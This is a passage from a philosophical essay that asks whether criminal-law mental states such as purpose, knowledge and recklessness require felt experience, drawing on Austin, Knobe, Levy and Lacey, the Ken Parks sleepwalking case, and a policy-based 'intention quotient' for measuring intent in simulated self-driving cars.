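Feeling most plausibly matters at the stage of appreciating the situation. Austin describes commanders who have excellent intelligence and excellent principles but choose a disastrous plan because they give the facts the wrong weight. He suspects that thoughtlessness and lack of imagination are often failures of this kind, and suggests that reading E. M. Forster's novels might help, although the reader would know no more afterwards. The failure lies in how much weight other people's suffering receives in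 the decision. A duplicate would give that suffering the same weight as its human counterpart would, even if novels work by making readers feel what others suffer.

A single event can involve several failures. Austin reprints the report of an 1874 manslaughter trial, *Regina v. Finney*. Finney, an asylum attendant, had bathed a patient called Watkins and asked him to get out so that he could run a clean bath. A new attendant at the next bath distracted Finney with a question. Finney then turned on the hot tap by mistake. Watkins was still in the bath, and the water scalded him to death.

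The judge told the jury that Finney would have been grossly negligent if he had turned the wrong tap knowing that Watkins was there, because he ought to have looked. But Finney had told Watkins, who could understand him, to get out, and thought that Watkins had done so. The jury acquitted him. Austin complains that the judge and counsel treated "mistake", "accident" and "inadvertence" as equivalent and did not make clear which act they were excusing. Finney was wrong about both the tap and the bath. The judge's direction made the case depend mainly on what Finney believed about the bath, and did not mention what he felt.

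### Foresight as an estimate

Finney's case suggests that the mental levels below purpose can be restated without mentioning experience, in terms of what chance of harm the agent estimated, whether that estimate could guide the choice, and what a reasonable agent would have estimated or done. The estimate need not be a number. A roofer who looks over the edge before throwing a slate, or pays a boy to keep people away, treats the danger as real even if he cannot put a figure on it.

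| Level | Chance of death the agent estimated | Could the estimate guide the choice? | A reasonable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Practically certain | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Recklessness | Substantial | Yes | Would not have taken the risk |
| Negligence | None, or far too low | There was no adequate estimate to guide it | Would have seen a substantial risk |
| Pure accident | Negligible | Yes, but it gave no reason to stop | Would have made a similar estimate |

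The middle column excludes information that the agent has but cannot use. Suppose a roofer's hand tightens on a slate because his nervous system has registered a wobble he never notices. He cannot take the danger into account when deciding whether to go on. Similarly, a self-driving car's camera module might estimate a 60% chance of a pedestrian ahead, but its steering module might never receive the figure. The car as a whole would then not have disregarded the risk, although whoever connected the modules might have been negligent.

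Whether someone was reckless depends on the value of what they were trying to achieve as well as the probability of harm they foresaw. A surgeon may justifiably operate on a dying patient while expecting a 30% chance that the operation will kill her. A roofer who accepts a 2% chance of killing a passer-by to save himself a walk to the skip has no such justification, even though the risk is much smaller.

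Negligence depends least on what went through the agent's mind. *J L Austin on excuses* gives the example of a man who digs a trench across a road to bring rainwater to his geraniums. If someone has an accident because of the trench, the man cannot excuse himself by saying that he never imagined it. People also expect more care when more is at stake. Austin remarks that someone can plead inadvertence for treading on a snail but not for treading on a baby, even if he really was not paying attention.

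For a functional duplicate, the reasonable agent is a reasonable human being. The comparison is less obvious for a car that can measure distances in the dark but cannot recognise a frightened face. If the car is held to the standard of a careful human driver, it may escape blame for missing something its radar should have detected. A standard based on a well-designed car would change whenever engineers built a better one.

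### Forgotten, avoided and vague risks

Forgetting makes it hard to say whether an estimate "could" guide a choice. Suppose a foreman tells a roofer at eight o'clock that a school party will pass below at noon. At noon the roofer is thinking about his lunch and throws a slate over the edge. If anyone had asked him who was in the street, he would have remembered the children at once. He was at least reckless if being able to recall the fact when asked is enough, but only negligent if the fact had to come to mind while he was deciding.

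The functional account does not settle which of these readings is right, but requiring felt experience would not help much either. A man absorbed in thoughts of lunch has plenty of experience but lacks the relevant information. How easily people can retrieve a memory also varies. One roofer might remember the warning on hearing a child's voice, while another might need the foreman to repeat all of it. Lawyers have to draw a line somewhere, and they may reasonably want to know why a roofer forgot. Whether the law's treatment of such lapses shows that it requires consciousness is a separate question.

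In cases of wilful blindness, the agent deliberately avoids finding out the truth. Suppose a stranger offers a courier £5,000 to carry an unlocked suitcase across a border. The courier thinks there is a 70% chance it contains drugs and decides not to look inside. He is well short of practical certainty, so he would count as reckless under the table. But he would probably count as knowing about the drugs under the Model Penal Code's rule on awareness of a high probability. In functional terms, the Code sets a lower threshold for knowing that a fact exists than for knowing that a result will follow.

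The courier's refusal to look is evidence about his motives. Someone who cares only about what is in the suitcase has no reason to turn down free information, because it can only improve his decision or leave it unchanged. If the courier would carry the suitcase whatever it contained, looking would not change his decision, and he is behaving just as someone who knew about the drugs would. If he would refuse to carry drugs but avoids looking so that he can keep the money and plead ignorance, he has chosen his own uncertainty. Either way, one has to examine not only his 70% estimate at the border but also his earlier decision not to look, which kept the estimate at 70%.

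The criminal law theorist Kimberly Ferzan described another difficult case, which she called "opaque recklessness". A driver weaves through heavy traffic, knowing that this is dangerous but never thinking about what exactly might go wrong, and hits a cyclist. Ferzan argued that people like him can be reckless. A strict reading of the table would make him only negligent, because he had no estimate of the chance of killing a cyclist. That seems too lenient, since he knew he was doing something dangerous and carried on.

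One way to decide is to find out what the driver's sense of danger was about. If he would have driven the same way past a row of cyclists but slowed down for a police car, he was worried about a fine. If he would have felt less uneasy driving just as fast on an empty road, his unease was at least partly about other people. In that case he had a rough estimate of the risk to them, although he had not considered cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers separately.

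Here a feeling seems to serve as foresight, since the driver's only warning may have been a knot in his stomach. The duplicate driver would need an unfelt alarm that sharpened its attention and inclined it to slow down. If such an alarm is possible, overriding it would be the same kind of choice as overriding fear. If nothing unfelt could do what fear does, feeling would matter to recklessness as a means of detecting risk. A driver who felt no fear but calculated the risk accurately and ignored it would still be reckless.

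### Measuring what an agent's policy does

Investigators often cannot open a machine and find an estimate of harm inside it. The computer scientist Filip Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that draws on a 2023 paper with seven co-authors, proposes a measure that uses the agent's policy instead. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. Given a model of the surroundings, a computer can calculate how likely a collision is if the car follows its actual policy. It can also find the policies that would make a collision as unlikely and as likely as possible. Cano Córdoba's "intention quotient" places the actual policy between these extremes:

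$$\text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\text{lowest}}}{P_{\text{highest}} - P_{\text{lowest}}}$$

Suppose that the most careful policy would leave a 0.1 chance of hitting a pedestrian, that a policy designed to hit him would succeed with a chance of 0.9, and that the car's actual policy gives a chance of 0.8. The quotient is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = \frac{0.7}{0.8} = 0.875.$$

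The car's policy therefore goes seven-eighths of the way from the safest possible policy to the most dangerous one.

Cano Córdoba calls the bottom of the fraction "agency", because it measures how much difference the agent could make. In this example it is 0.8. If ice on the road meant that every policy gave a chance between 0.79 and 0.81, a policy with a chance of 0.8075 would also score 0.875, but the agency would be only 0.02. The car could do almost nothing to save or endanger the pedestrian, so we could learn very little about the car from its score.

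When the analysis covers a series of moments, those with more agency count for more. Suppose the car scores 0.875 while agency is 0.8. In the last instant, when agency is only 0.05, it brakes as hard as it can and scores 0. A simple average would be about 0.44, but the weighted average is 0.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82, so braking when it can no longer make much difference barely lowers the score.

The result also depends on which policies are compared. A policy of never leaving the garage would prevent every collision, but it is not a useful standard for driving. Cano Córdoba's simulation excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. If the manufacturer persuaded a court to consider only policies that keep to a tight delivery schedule, and the lowest chance of a collision rose to 0.7, the car in the example would score 0.5 instead of 0.875.

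Even in a fair comparison, an agent that does not intend harm can have a high quotient. A badly trained car may brake so late that it hits pedestrians nearly as often as a car designed to hit them. A car may also endanger a pedestrian as a side effect of driving fast for a passenger in a hurry. Cano Córdoba therefore treats a high quotient as evidence of intention, not proof.

Similar scenarios can distinguish the hurried car from a hostile one. Suppose the pedestrian now stands to one side and the quickest route avoids him. Depending on what the car does, the chance of hitting him ranges from 0 to 0.9. The hurried car takes the clear route and has a 0.05 chance of hitting him, while the hostile car swerves towards him and has a 0.85 chance. Over both scenarios, the weighted quotient is about 0.44 for the hurried car and 0.91 for the hostile one. This comparison resembles the counterfactual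 test of intention because it changes the situation so that the harm no longer helps the agent achieve its goal.

Cano Córdoba tried the method on a simulated collision at a crossing, where a parked truck hid the pedestrian and a puddle made the road slippery. He had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. In the original scenario its quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, below the 0.5 he required for a verdict. He then generated variations with a drier road, a clear view or a pedestrian who behaved differently. With 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to 0.84, above his threshold of 0.75, and agency reached 0.50, which was enough to count as evidence of intention.

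He also compared three drivers in the same setting. The hostile driver scored 0.86 and a cautious one 0.14. A reckless driver, which ignored the pedestrian's position, scored 0.53, and 100 scenarios were not enough to reach a verdict on it. These results match how he designed the drivers, so they show that the method can recover deliberately built-in differences. He notes that a fuller validation would compare the scores with people's judgments of the drivers' intentions.

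The measure does not include the agent's beliefs, so it cannot reliably separate intention from what Austin called a mistake. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. It accelerates in slow zones and appears to speed on purpose, although it is trying to obey the limit. He replies that the fault is systematic and that the car is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds intentionally, meaning that the two behave the same.

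That is a weaker sense of "functional" than the one in the debate about guilt, which includes how inner states interact. The two cars would behave differently if they received the correct limit by radio, because only the car that misreads signs would slow down. Testing more scenarios therefore distinguishes the cars only if some scenarios correct the false belief. Until that belief is corrected, the cars may be equally dangerous to other road users, but they need different repairs, and a human driver who misread a sign would deserve less blame than one who ignored it.

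Recklessness and negligence can be similarly hard to tell apart. Cano Córdoba expects both to produce middling scores, and a driver who estimates the risk and ignores it may take the same route as one who never notices it. Distinguishing them requires evidence about the estimate itself, from the driver's answers or, in a machine, from its internal workings.

### What people call intentional

Jurors' own understanding of "intentional" may not match any of these definitions. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, studied how people understand the word, using stories about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about the harm and only wants to make as much money as he can. The company starts the programme,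 and the environment suffers. Other participants read a version in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent.

In Knobe's later summary of his results, 82% of participants said that the chairman in the harmful version harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said that the chairman in the helpful version helped it intentionally. A second pair of stories with the same structure gave similar results. By the counterfactual test, the chairman intended neither effect, because he would have started the programme even if the same harm or benefit had been certain to happen without it.

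*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, divides the explanations into two groups. Some attribute participants' answers to the concept of intentional action itself. On these accounts, whether an act counts as intentional may depend partly on whether its effect is bad. Others attribute the answers to something else. For example, participants may have wanted to blame the chairman and chosen the only answer that let them do so. Knobe thinks ordinary language can offer some guidance on what is intentional, but he does not treat it as the final authority.

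If jurors reason in the same way, the effect could work against defendants. Criminal trials nearly always concern harmful outcomes, so jurors are in the position of the participants who read the harmful version. They might call a death intentional when the defendant foresaw it but did not aim at it. This would matter little where knowledge is enough for the offence, but where the prosecution has to prove purpose, jurors could convict someone who only had knowledge. The reasoning could also become circular, because jurors are supposed to use the defendant's state of mind to decide how much he is to blame. However, Knobe's participants were not jurors, and nobody had given them a legal definition or asked them to reach a verdict together.

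The answers also suggest that people do not require a felt attitude towards a harm before they call it intentional. The chairman shows no hatred of the environment and no pleasure in damaging it, yet four out of five participants said he harmed it intentionally. They presumably assumed that he had feelings about other things, so the experiment does not show what they would say about a duplicate chairman who had none.

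How someone describes a side effect can change the verdict too. Austin imagined an official rushing to stop a riot who knowingly drives over a child's go-cart rather than stop to move it. Austin claimed that the man does this deliberately but not intentionally. When Hansen and Chemla gave people the story without comment and asked which word fitted better, 27 chose "deliberately" and 32 "intentionally". With Austin's explanation added, 50 chose "deliberately" and 8 "intentionally". With an explanation for the opposite view, 5 chose "deliberately" and 54 "intentionally".

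Lawyers offer juries competing explanations of this kind in their closing speeches. But Hansen and Chemla suspect that participants read the explanations they were given as instructions about the correct answer. If so, a judge who clearly defines "intentionally" might similarly influence a jury to keep foresight separate from purpose.

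## What criminal law means by "conscious"

The usual American definition of purpose contains an unclear word, "conscious". Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely if causing a result is his "conscious object", and recklessly if he "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025) gives Oregon's wording as "conscious objective". The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* uses "consciously desires", and gives the example of someone who pulls the trigger of a loaded gun with the goal of killing the victim.

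Suppose the duplicate roofer stands trial for pushing the slate onto its enemy. If "conscious" means felt, the duplicate's object was not conscious, and the jury should find that it did not act purposely. If "conscious" means accessible, in Block's sense of being available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, the duplicate fully meets the definition. The American Law Institute's explanatory notes to the Code list the levels of culpability without defining the word, and refer readers to separate commentaries.

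### Clues in the wording

The Code uses "conscious" in more than one sense. Its list of involuntary movements puts "unconsciousness" next to "sleep", so "unconsciousness" presumably means not being awake. The same list ends with movements that are not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". A driver who changes gear out of habit still feels the lever in her hand, so the contrast with "habitual" makes more sense if "conscious" means that she is thinking about the movement than if it means that she feels it.

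Two other provisions show how the drafters understood conscious disregard. For harm caused recklessly, the rule on causation refers to the risk "of which the actor is aware". Under the rule on intoxication, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* includes, a person who fails to notice a risk because he got himself drunk still counts as reckless if he would have been aware of it when sober. Both provisions treat conscious disregard as awareness of a risk, and Oregon's definition puts awareness and conscious disregard side by side. People are aware of facts, so the reckless person needs a piece of information. That favours access, although someone could still insist that the awareness has to be felt.

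The drafters wrote a special recklessness rule for the drunk driver, who may have no thought of the risk at all, felt or unfelt, because the ordinary definition would have let him off. This suggests that a sober driver must be aware of the risk to be reckless.

The word "conscious" in "conscious object" seems to exclude aims that people do not know they have. In *Responsibility without Consciousness*, the legal theorist Lacey (2016) recalls a psychoanalytic suggestion by the philosopher Richard Wollheim that many offenders feel guilty before they commit any crime, and break the law in the fantasy that punishment will relieve them. A burglar of this kind might drop his wallet at the scene. Being caught may be his object, but it is not his conscious object on either reading, because he does not feel the wish and cannot plan with it.

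### Feeling without control

Other cases separate the two readings, but only by showing that a person can feel a movement without acting voluntarily. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient feels the leg kick, but if the kick breaks the doctor's glasses, the patient has not acted voluntarily, because the Code excludes reflexes. The Code also excludes conduct under hypnosis, although a hypnotised person presumably still feels things.

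The same result holds for recklessness, as we can see by adapting Block's example of the pneumatic drill. Suppose a carpenter's saw is throwing splinters over a fence, and a child is chattering on the other side. The carpenter is absorbed in a radio play, and at noon he suddenly realises that he has been hearing the child for some time. If Block is right about such cases, the carpenter experienced the sound all along. But he could consciously disregard the danger to the child only if he carried on sawing after noon, because until then he could not take the child into account.

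Someone who favours the felt reading could fairly answer that the carpenter needed to feel the thought that a child might get hurt, not just the sound of her voice. He had no such thought before noon. But such a thought would also have been available to guide his actions, so the example gives no reason to think that its feel matters separately.

Testing whether access is enough without feeling would require a defendant who could plan, explain and restrain themselves but felt nothing. Sleepwalkers might seem close, since some do complicated things while apparently unconscious.

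### The case of Ken Parks

On the evening of 23 May 1987, a Canadian named Ken Parks lay down on his couch to watch television. He fell asleep between one and two in the morning, according to *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism* (Edwardh, 2004). Several hours later he got up, put on his shoes and jacket, and went out, leaving the front door open, which he never did. He drove about 23 kilometres, mostly by superhighway, to his in-laws' townhouse, where he stabbed them both, killing his mother-in-law and severely wounding his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and told the officers he had done something terrible.

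The prosecution charged Parks with first-degree murder and attempted murder. The experts who testified agreed that he had been sleepwalking, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary. Parks said he had an excellent relationship with his in-laws. The only defence the trial judge put to the jury was automatism, the claim that his movements were not voluntary acts. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder.

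By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 1992, the issue was which kind of acquittal Parks should have. If sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind", the proper verdict was not guilty by reason of insanity. The court upheld the ordinary acquittal, with two judges dissenting in part. Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complained that the judges did not satisfactorily clarify the line between the two kinds of automatism or say where sleepwalking belongs. The judges did not have to decide whether Parks lacked feeling or lacked access, since either finding would have helped him.

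Sifferd's *Unconscious Mens Rea* reports the philosopher Neil Levy's analysis of Parks. Levy argues that people are morally responsible only for acts whose moral significance they are conscious of, and he uses Parks as an example. He thinks Parks acted only from routines that a sleeper can run without supervision, such as those for opening doors, avoiding furniture and even driving a car. But a sleeper has little capacity to deliberate or stop himself, and only fragments of his memories, plans and values influence what he does. Parks could therefore steer a car but could not weigh the attack against his affection for the people he was attacking.

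This explanation concerns only what Parks could do. Lacey points out that Levy's standard is access consciousness, which requires that a fact be readily available to a person but not that it be at the front of his mind. But Parks, like other sleepwalkers, probably lost both feeling and access at the same time.

We can try to separate felt experience from the ability to consider one's actions by changing the details of the Parks case. Suppose researchers discovered that sleepwalkers have vivid experiences, and that Parks had felt the wheel in his hands and terror in the house. His acquittal would still seem correct, because he would still have been unable to consider what he was doing. Now suppose that he felt nothing, but remembered that he stood to inherit the townhouse, took a back road to avoid witnesses, and waited outside until the lights went off. Few jurors would excuse him, but many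 would not believe that he felt nothing. The second case is therefore weaker evidence than the first, since people who reject its premise may be responding to feelings they still assume he had.

The drive also shows that a functional reading must specify the right functions. Information about lanes, bends and other cars must have guided Parks's movements for 23 kilometres. If guiding movement were enough for consciousness in the legal sense, he would have been conscious throughout. He lacked a connection between that information and the rest of his mind.

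### Habit

A commuter can drive home on a familiar road and remember nothing of the journey. To an observer, she might look much like Parks on the superhighway, and she may have been thinking about the road as little as he was. The Code would still treat her driving as voluntary, because it accepts habitual effort as well as conscious effort.

Unlike Parks, whose plans and values could not interrupt his routine, the commuter can interrupt hers when something goes wrong. Sifferd explains that the brain's executive processes, which manage attention, planning and inhibition, become active when a routine is no longer enough to reach a person's goals. If a child runs into the road, the commuter stops thinking about dinner and brakes. If she notices she has turned towards her old house, she turns back.

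A court can call the commuter's driving voluntary without knowing whether she felt each turn of the wheel, though she presumably also feels more than a sleepwalker does. Sifferd adds that executive processes are not themselves conscious, although people are usually aware of their effects. If so, the commuter controls her habits partly through processes she does not feel.

### The forgotten weekend

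Lapses make it harder to say what "conscious" means, because the person is awake and able to think but misses the one fact that matters. Sifferd describes a case she watched at the criminal courthouse in Chicago. A father she calls Bert had his two children, aged six and eight, every other weekend. They let themselves into his flat and waited for him to come home from work. One Friday he flew to Las Vegas straight from work. Their mother had also left town. The flat had no working telephone and very little food, and the children stayed there alone until they went back to school on Monday, hungry and dirty.

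As Sifferd describes it, the Illinois child abandonment law applied to someone who knowingly left a child under 12 alone for 24 hours or more. Bert's lawyer argued that Bert had not known it was his weekend. The judge was willing to assume that he had honestly forgotten, but replied that "the state of Illinois just doesn't let you forget to feed your kids". She found him guilty and sentenced him to probation.

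On Levy's account, Bert was not morally responsible for abandoning the children because he was unaware he was doing so. A common way to convict such people is to trace the harm back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may not understand what he is doing when he hits a bus stop, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Sifferd finds no similar choice in Bert's past. He had discussed the schedule with the children's mother outside her flat some weeks earlier. He never wrote down appointments, owned no calendar, and said it had not occurred to him to set a reminder. Perhaps he once ignored a teacher who told him to write down his homework, but he could not have foreseen then that he would abandon children who weren't yet born.

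Sifferd still thinks the judge was right. People can control themselves over time as well as at the moment of acting. Bert could have bought a calendar, made a habit of checking his commitments before leaving town, or trained himself to think of the children when he made plans. He had the ability to make such a lapse less likely and did not use it. Sifferd contrasts him with a driver who hits a pedestrian during a seizure he had no reason to expect. The accident did not result from any fault in how the driver used his abilities, whereas Bert's lapse reflected how he had managed his life.

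Her argument explains convictions for negligence well, but not this one. The law required Bert to have acted "knowingly", and he did not know. The judge either ignored that word or stretched it to cover a fact Bert had once been told. The case shows that judges sometimes punish people who were unaware of the harm, but it is poor evidence of what legislatures mean when they require awareness. Legislatures can require a lesser mental state when they want to. According to Sifferd, child neglect and endangerment laws range from requiring negligence in Nebraska to requiring wilfulness in Mississippi, and most name no mental state.

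The reasons for Bert's conviction are more useful to the debate about feeling than the conviction itself. His many experiences on the flight to Las Vegas neither excused him nor helped convict him. Sifferd bases his guilt on his abilities to plan, remember and form habits, which a functional duplicate of Bert would also have. However, one technique she includes is to associate the children with strong feelings so that they come to mind more readily. A duplicate without feelings would need something else that made thoughts of the children equally hard to ignore.

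To Lacey, such cases suggest that criminal law assigns responsibility on several grounds. She argues that English courts most often base it on what defendants knew and chose, but sometimes on the attitude or character their acts reveal, or on their having caused a harm or created a risk. A man who never considers whether a woman consents to sex has not consciously disregarded anything, but a court may hold him responsible for the attitude that this failure reveals.

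She also argues that even Levy's test is not purely factual. Her example is a group of journalists who paid prison and immigration officials for information without knowing that this was an offence or that prison staff counted as public officials. Whether the law was "readily available" to them seems to depend partly on what journalists ought to find out. One could measure how much prompting they would have needed to realise that they were breaking the law, but a court would still have to decide how much is too much. If "conscious" in criminal law means accessible, what counts as conscious depends partly on a judgment about what people should keep in mind.

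### What a trial can prove

The wording and the cases may lean towards access because of how trials work. *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (Chatterjee and Fromer, 2019) compares proving a mental state to mind reading, because nobody can observe one directly. A prosecutor can show that the roofer found out when his enemy walked to work, loosened the slate the night before, and warned a friend to stay off the street. From these facts the jury infers that he meant to kill.

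A functional duplicate of the roofer would leave the same evidence. It would have warned the same friend, and its voice would tremble at the same points in its testimony. A jury that convicted the roofer would convict the duplicate too. One might conclude that the guilty state is a functional one, since the jury examined only function.

This argument confuses the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, so a sample from a burgled house might convict either twin if the jury did not know about the other, even though only one of them was the burglar. Similarly, even if a jury would convict the duplicate, that does not show that the duplicate has the mental state the jury attributes to it.

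The duplicate's lawyer would also have a new argument. Jurors who infer a person's intention from his conduct probably rely in part on the assumption that he is built as they are. If the lawyer proved that her client felt nothing, the judge would have to decide whether this was relevant to "conscious object". Earlier verdicts would not settle the question, because no human defendant had ever raised the point.

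A better version of the argument is that the Code requires prosecutors to prove every element of an offence beyond a reasonable doubt, yet they do not ordinarily offer evidence that a defendant has felt experience. This suggests that felt experience is not an element. But prosecutors may leave it out because nobody doubts that the defendant has it. They rarely offer evidence that a murder victim was human for the same reason, even though murder requires a human victim.

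Lacey's history of the criminal trial gives another reason not to define guilt by the methods used to prove it. In the eighteenth century, an English trial for a serious crime lasted about twenty minutes on average. Defendants usually had no lawyer, and the courts had no system of appeals for testing points of law. Such a trial could not examine a conscious state of mind in any detail, so it relied on the defendant's reputation and on what his conduct suggested about his character. If guilt were whatever trials examine, it would have been largely a matter of reputation in 1750 and would have changed when procedure improved.

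Lacey might accept much of that. She thinks legal institutions create legal responsibility, rather than trying to detect a fact that existed before them. On this view, it is easier to argue from how courts prove a mental state to how the law defines it. But the view gives a court no reason to treat its practice with human defendants as binding for a different kind of defendant, because the institution that made the standard could change it.

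### What makes a difference to the act

A more ambitious argument starts from the law's requirement that mental states help cause actions. Louis wanted his uncle dead but ran him over by accident, which is not murder because murder requires that the intention help produce the killing. Chatterjee and Fromer describe volition, the mental state behind every voluntary act, as the cause of willed actions, and the Code requires a movement to be a "product" of effort or determination. If felt experience has no effects, as some philosophers believe, it cannot be the state that the law requires.

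The requirement that the guilty state produce the act is plausible for purpose but not for knowledge. The roofer who tips a pallet of slates onto a crowded pavement does it because of an inspection, not because he knows that people will die. If that knowledge had any influence, it would hold him back. The same is true of a driver who knows that he is taking a risk. With a small change, the argument can instead require that the guilty state be able to produce or prevent the act, which an experience without effects could not do.

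The assumption that experience has no effects is harder to defend. Kirk argued that people could not compare two wines by taste if their experiences had no effects. If feelings do have effects, the argument does not count against them. A surge of hatred may move the roofer's arm, while something unfelt moves the duplicate's. Laws sometimes specify how an effect must be produced, so it may not help to add that only the effect on the arm matters legally. For example, a statute could require people to sign their wills in ink even if a laser would leave an equally permanent mark.

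Even if experience has no effects, it could still be an element of a crime. The Code counts certain circumstances as elements, and they need not influence what anyone does. For example, a person is guilty of handling stolen goods only if the goods really are stolen, even if that fact makes no difference to how the person handles them. The law could likewise require both an intention that produces the act and a feeling that accompanies it without affecting it.

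A legislature would have no obvious reason to want such a rule. The theft matters because it is part of the wrong done to the owner, but a feeling with no effects would not make the victim's death any worse or the killer any more dangerous. Supporters of the rule would probably say that the feeling makes the killer deserve his punishment. That may be right, but it is a claim about why the state punishes people, and it cannot be settled by the phrase "conscious object" or by what caused the act.

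### Taking experience for granted

The people who wrote these definitions probably never asked whether a defendant could have all the relevant abilities without feeling anything. Lacey mentions the "hard problem", the puzzle of why there is any felt experience, but sets it aside and takes human consciousness and its significance as given. Morse makes a similar assumption when he pictures responsible people as conscious agents. According to Chatterjee and Fromer, the law has been able to avoid the question because conscious and functional properties typically occur together in humans, for whom lawmakers designed it.

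This weakens both sides. A defender of the felt reading can say that experience was always part of what the law meant, and that nobody mentioned it because every defendant had it. But people also take for granted things that do not matter to them. For example, legislators who banned opening other people's letters when every letter was on paper would have taken the paper for granted, but they may not have cared about it. A judge has good reason to extend their law to email if they wanted to protect privacy, but not if they wanted to protect the post office's seals.

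### Different aims in different areas of law

Chatterjee and Fromer apply this way of thinking to copyright. American courts hold people liable for copying a protected work even if they did not know they were copying, but most still require the copying to be a volitional act. The requirement became important when the Church of Scientology sued internet companies whose servers had automatically copied messages containing its texts. The court held that a customer's use of the companies' systems to make a copy was not enough to make the companies liable. In 2008, another court said that asking a human employee to make a copy differs significantly from giving a command to a machine, which "engages in no volitional conduct".

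Chatterjee and Fromer think this contrast has a strange consequence. If a person replaced each computer on the internet, copying whatever arrived and passing it on, the network would be slower but would do the same thing. Yet the courts' reasoning implies that there would be volition at every step of this network and none in the ordinary one.

Chatterjee and Fromer propose that copyright may require only "functional volition". On the usual American view, copyright exists to give authors an incentive to create, partly by discouraging other people from copying their work. An agent can respond to that discouragement if it can stop, consider whether the material is likely to be protected, and refuse to copy it. A simple photocopier cannot do this, because it copies whatever is on the glass when someone presses the button, but more sophisticated software might be able to. If the law also expects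 a judgment about fair use, which permits some copying of protected work, the agent needs much more advanced abilities. In 2019, Chatterjee and Fromer thought machines with those abilities were still far off.

They find some support in the case of the singer Michael Bolton, whom a court held liable for subconsciously copying a song by the Isley Brothers. They ask why copyright liability would require a singer to feel anything if it does not require him to know that he is copying. They acknowledge that lacking this knowledge is different from lacking feeling. Bolton may have been unaware of his source, but he was awake and presumably had feelings.

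The conclusion is easier to accept because nobody would punish the software. The company that provides it would be liable, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does. The company can be held responsible without anyone treating the software as a responsible agent.

Criminal law may be different, and here Chatterjee and Fromer are more cautious. They say that someone could coherently hold that function is enough for volition in copyright but not in criminal law, because the aim of punishment requires people to have consciously experienced what they did. They neither defend nor reject this argument. They also offer a preliminary general hypothesis that experience may matter to the law when it treats someone as a holder of rights, such as an author, or as an autonomous and responsible agent, such as a convicted criminal. When the law only protects other people from someone, function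 may be enough. Yet they also question whether moral agency requires experience. A machine with every human functional property could deliberate about right and wrong and act on its conclusions, and they wonder why lacking a felt quality should disqualify it.

The hypothesis is hard to apply to a murder trial because criminal law aims at both protection and retribution. Sifferd notes that most scholars and American codes combine retribution with aims such as deterring and rehabilitating offenders. On one common view, what an offender deserves limits the sentence, and the other aims help to set it within that limit. If Chatterjee and Fromer are right, function might be enough for protection but not for retribution. But a jury decides only once whether killing was the defendant's "conscious object", so the phrase can't have a different meaning for each aim.

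Lacey's work suggests a way round this. She separates whether someone is the kind of being that can be responsible from whether he is responsible for a particular act. A six-year-old may push another child off a wall on purpose, and may even have planned it. A court would not convict him, because he is too young to be a defendant, even though he had a purpose. Someone who thinks that punishment requires felt experience could treat the duplicate roofer in the same way. They could accept that its conscious object was to kill its enemy, in the sense the Code appears to give those words, and dispute only whether such a being can deserve blame for it.

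## Moral responsibility without experience

Even if the duplicate roofer meant to kill its enemy, it might still be the wrong kind of thing to blame, as a wasp is when it stings someone. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, define moral responsibility as deserving blame for bad things and praise for good ones, so the duplicate is responsible for the killing only if it deserves blame.

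### Levy's condition

Neil Levy, who thinks the sleepwalker Ken Parks could not weigh what he was doing, sets out a general condition on responsibility in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). As Caruso (2015) explains in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, to be responsible for an act, a person must be conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. For a bad act, these are the facts that make it bad, as the person sees them. A man who stirs white powder into his aunt's tea, believing it is arsenic, meets the condition even if the powder is sugar. Levy does not require people to be conscious of every mental state that shapes their behaviour, remarking that nobody would then be responsible for anything.

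Levy uses "conscious" to mean something close to Block's access consciousness. To be conscious of a fact, a person must be able to recall it easily, given a wide range of ordinary cues, and it must be shaping what she does or thinks. In one of his examples, a woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to see friends that evening. While dressing, she picks out the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. The date seems to be influencing her choice, but she has looked at a calendar and walked past her wedding photographs without remembering it, so she cannot recall it easily. Levy thinks the choice of necklace does not make her responsible for forgetting.

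His two reasons for the condition concern control and the expression of values. On the theory of consciousness he accepts, the brain broadcasts conscious information to many of its systems at once, so a person can compare it with her other beliefs and values. She can then control what she does in light of her reasons, and her act expresses her values rather than a fragment of them. Caruso retells the case of a woman who took a sleeping drug, got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks. She remembered nothing afterwards. If one of those friends had been trying to give up alcohol, she could hardly have taken that into account, and the invitation would have been poor evidence of how much she cared about him.

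Levy also believes, for separate reasons involving luck, that nobody is ever truly responsible. His thesis is therefore about what responsibility would require, and he hopes it will at least lead people to blame one another less often.

### Forgetting and caring

Some philosophers think Levy's condition excuses too many people and denies others the praise they deserve. Shepherd and Levy discuss Nomy Arpaly's example of Huck Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim escape although he believes he ought to hand Jim over. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise, even though he does not recognise the facts that make his act right as reasons for it. Levy has to deny that Huck deserves praise, because Huck could not assess those facts against his other beliefs and values.

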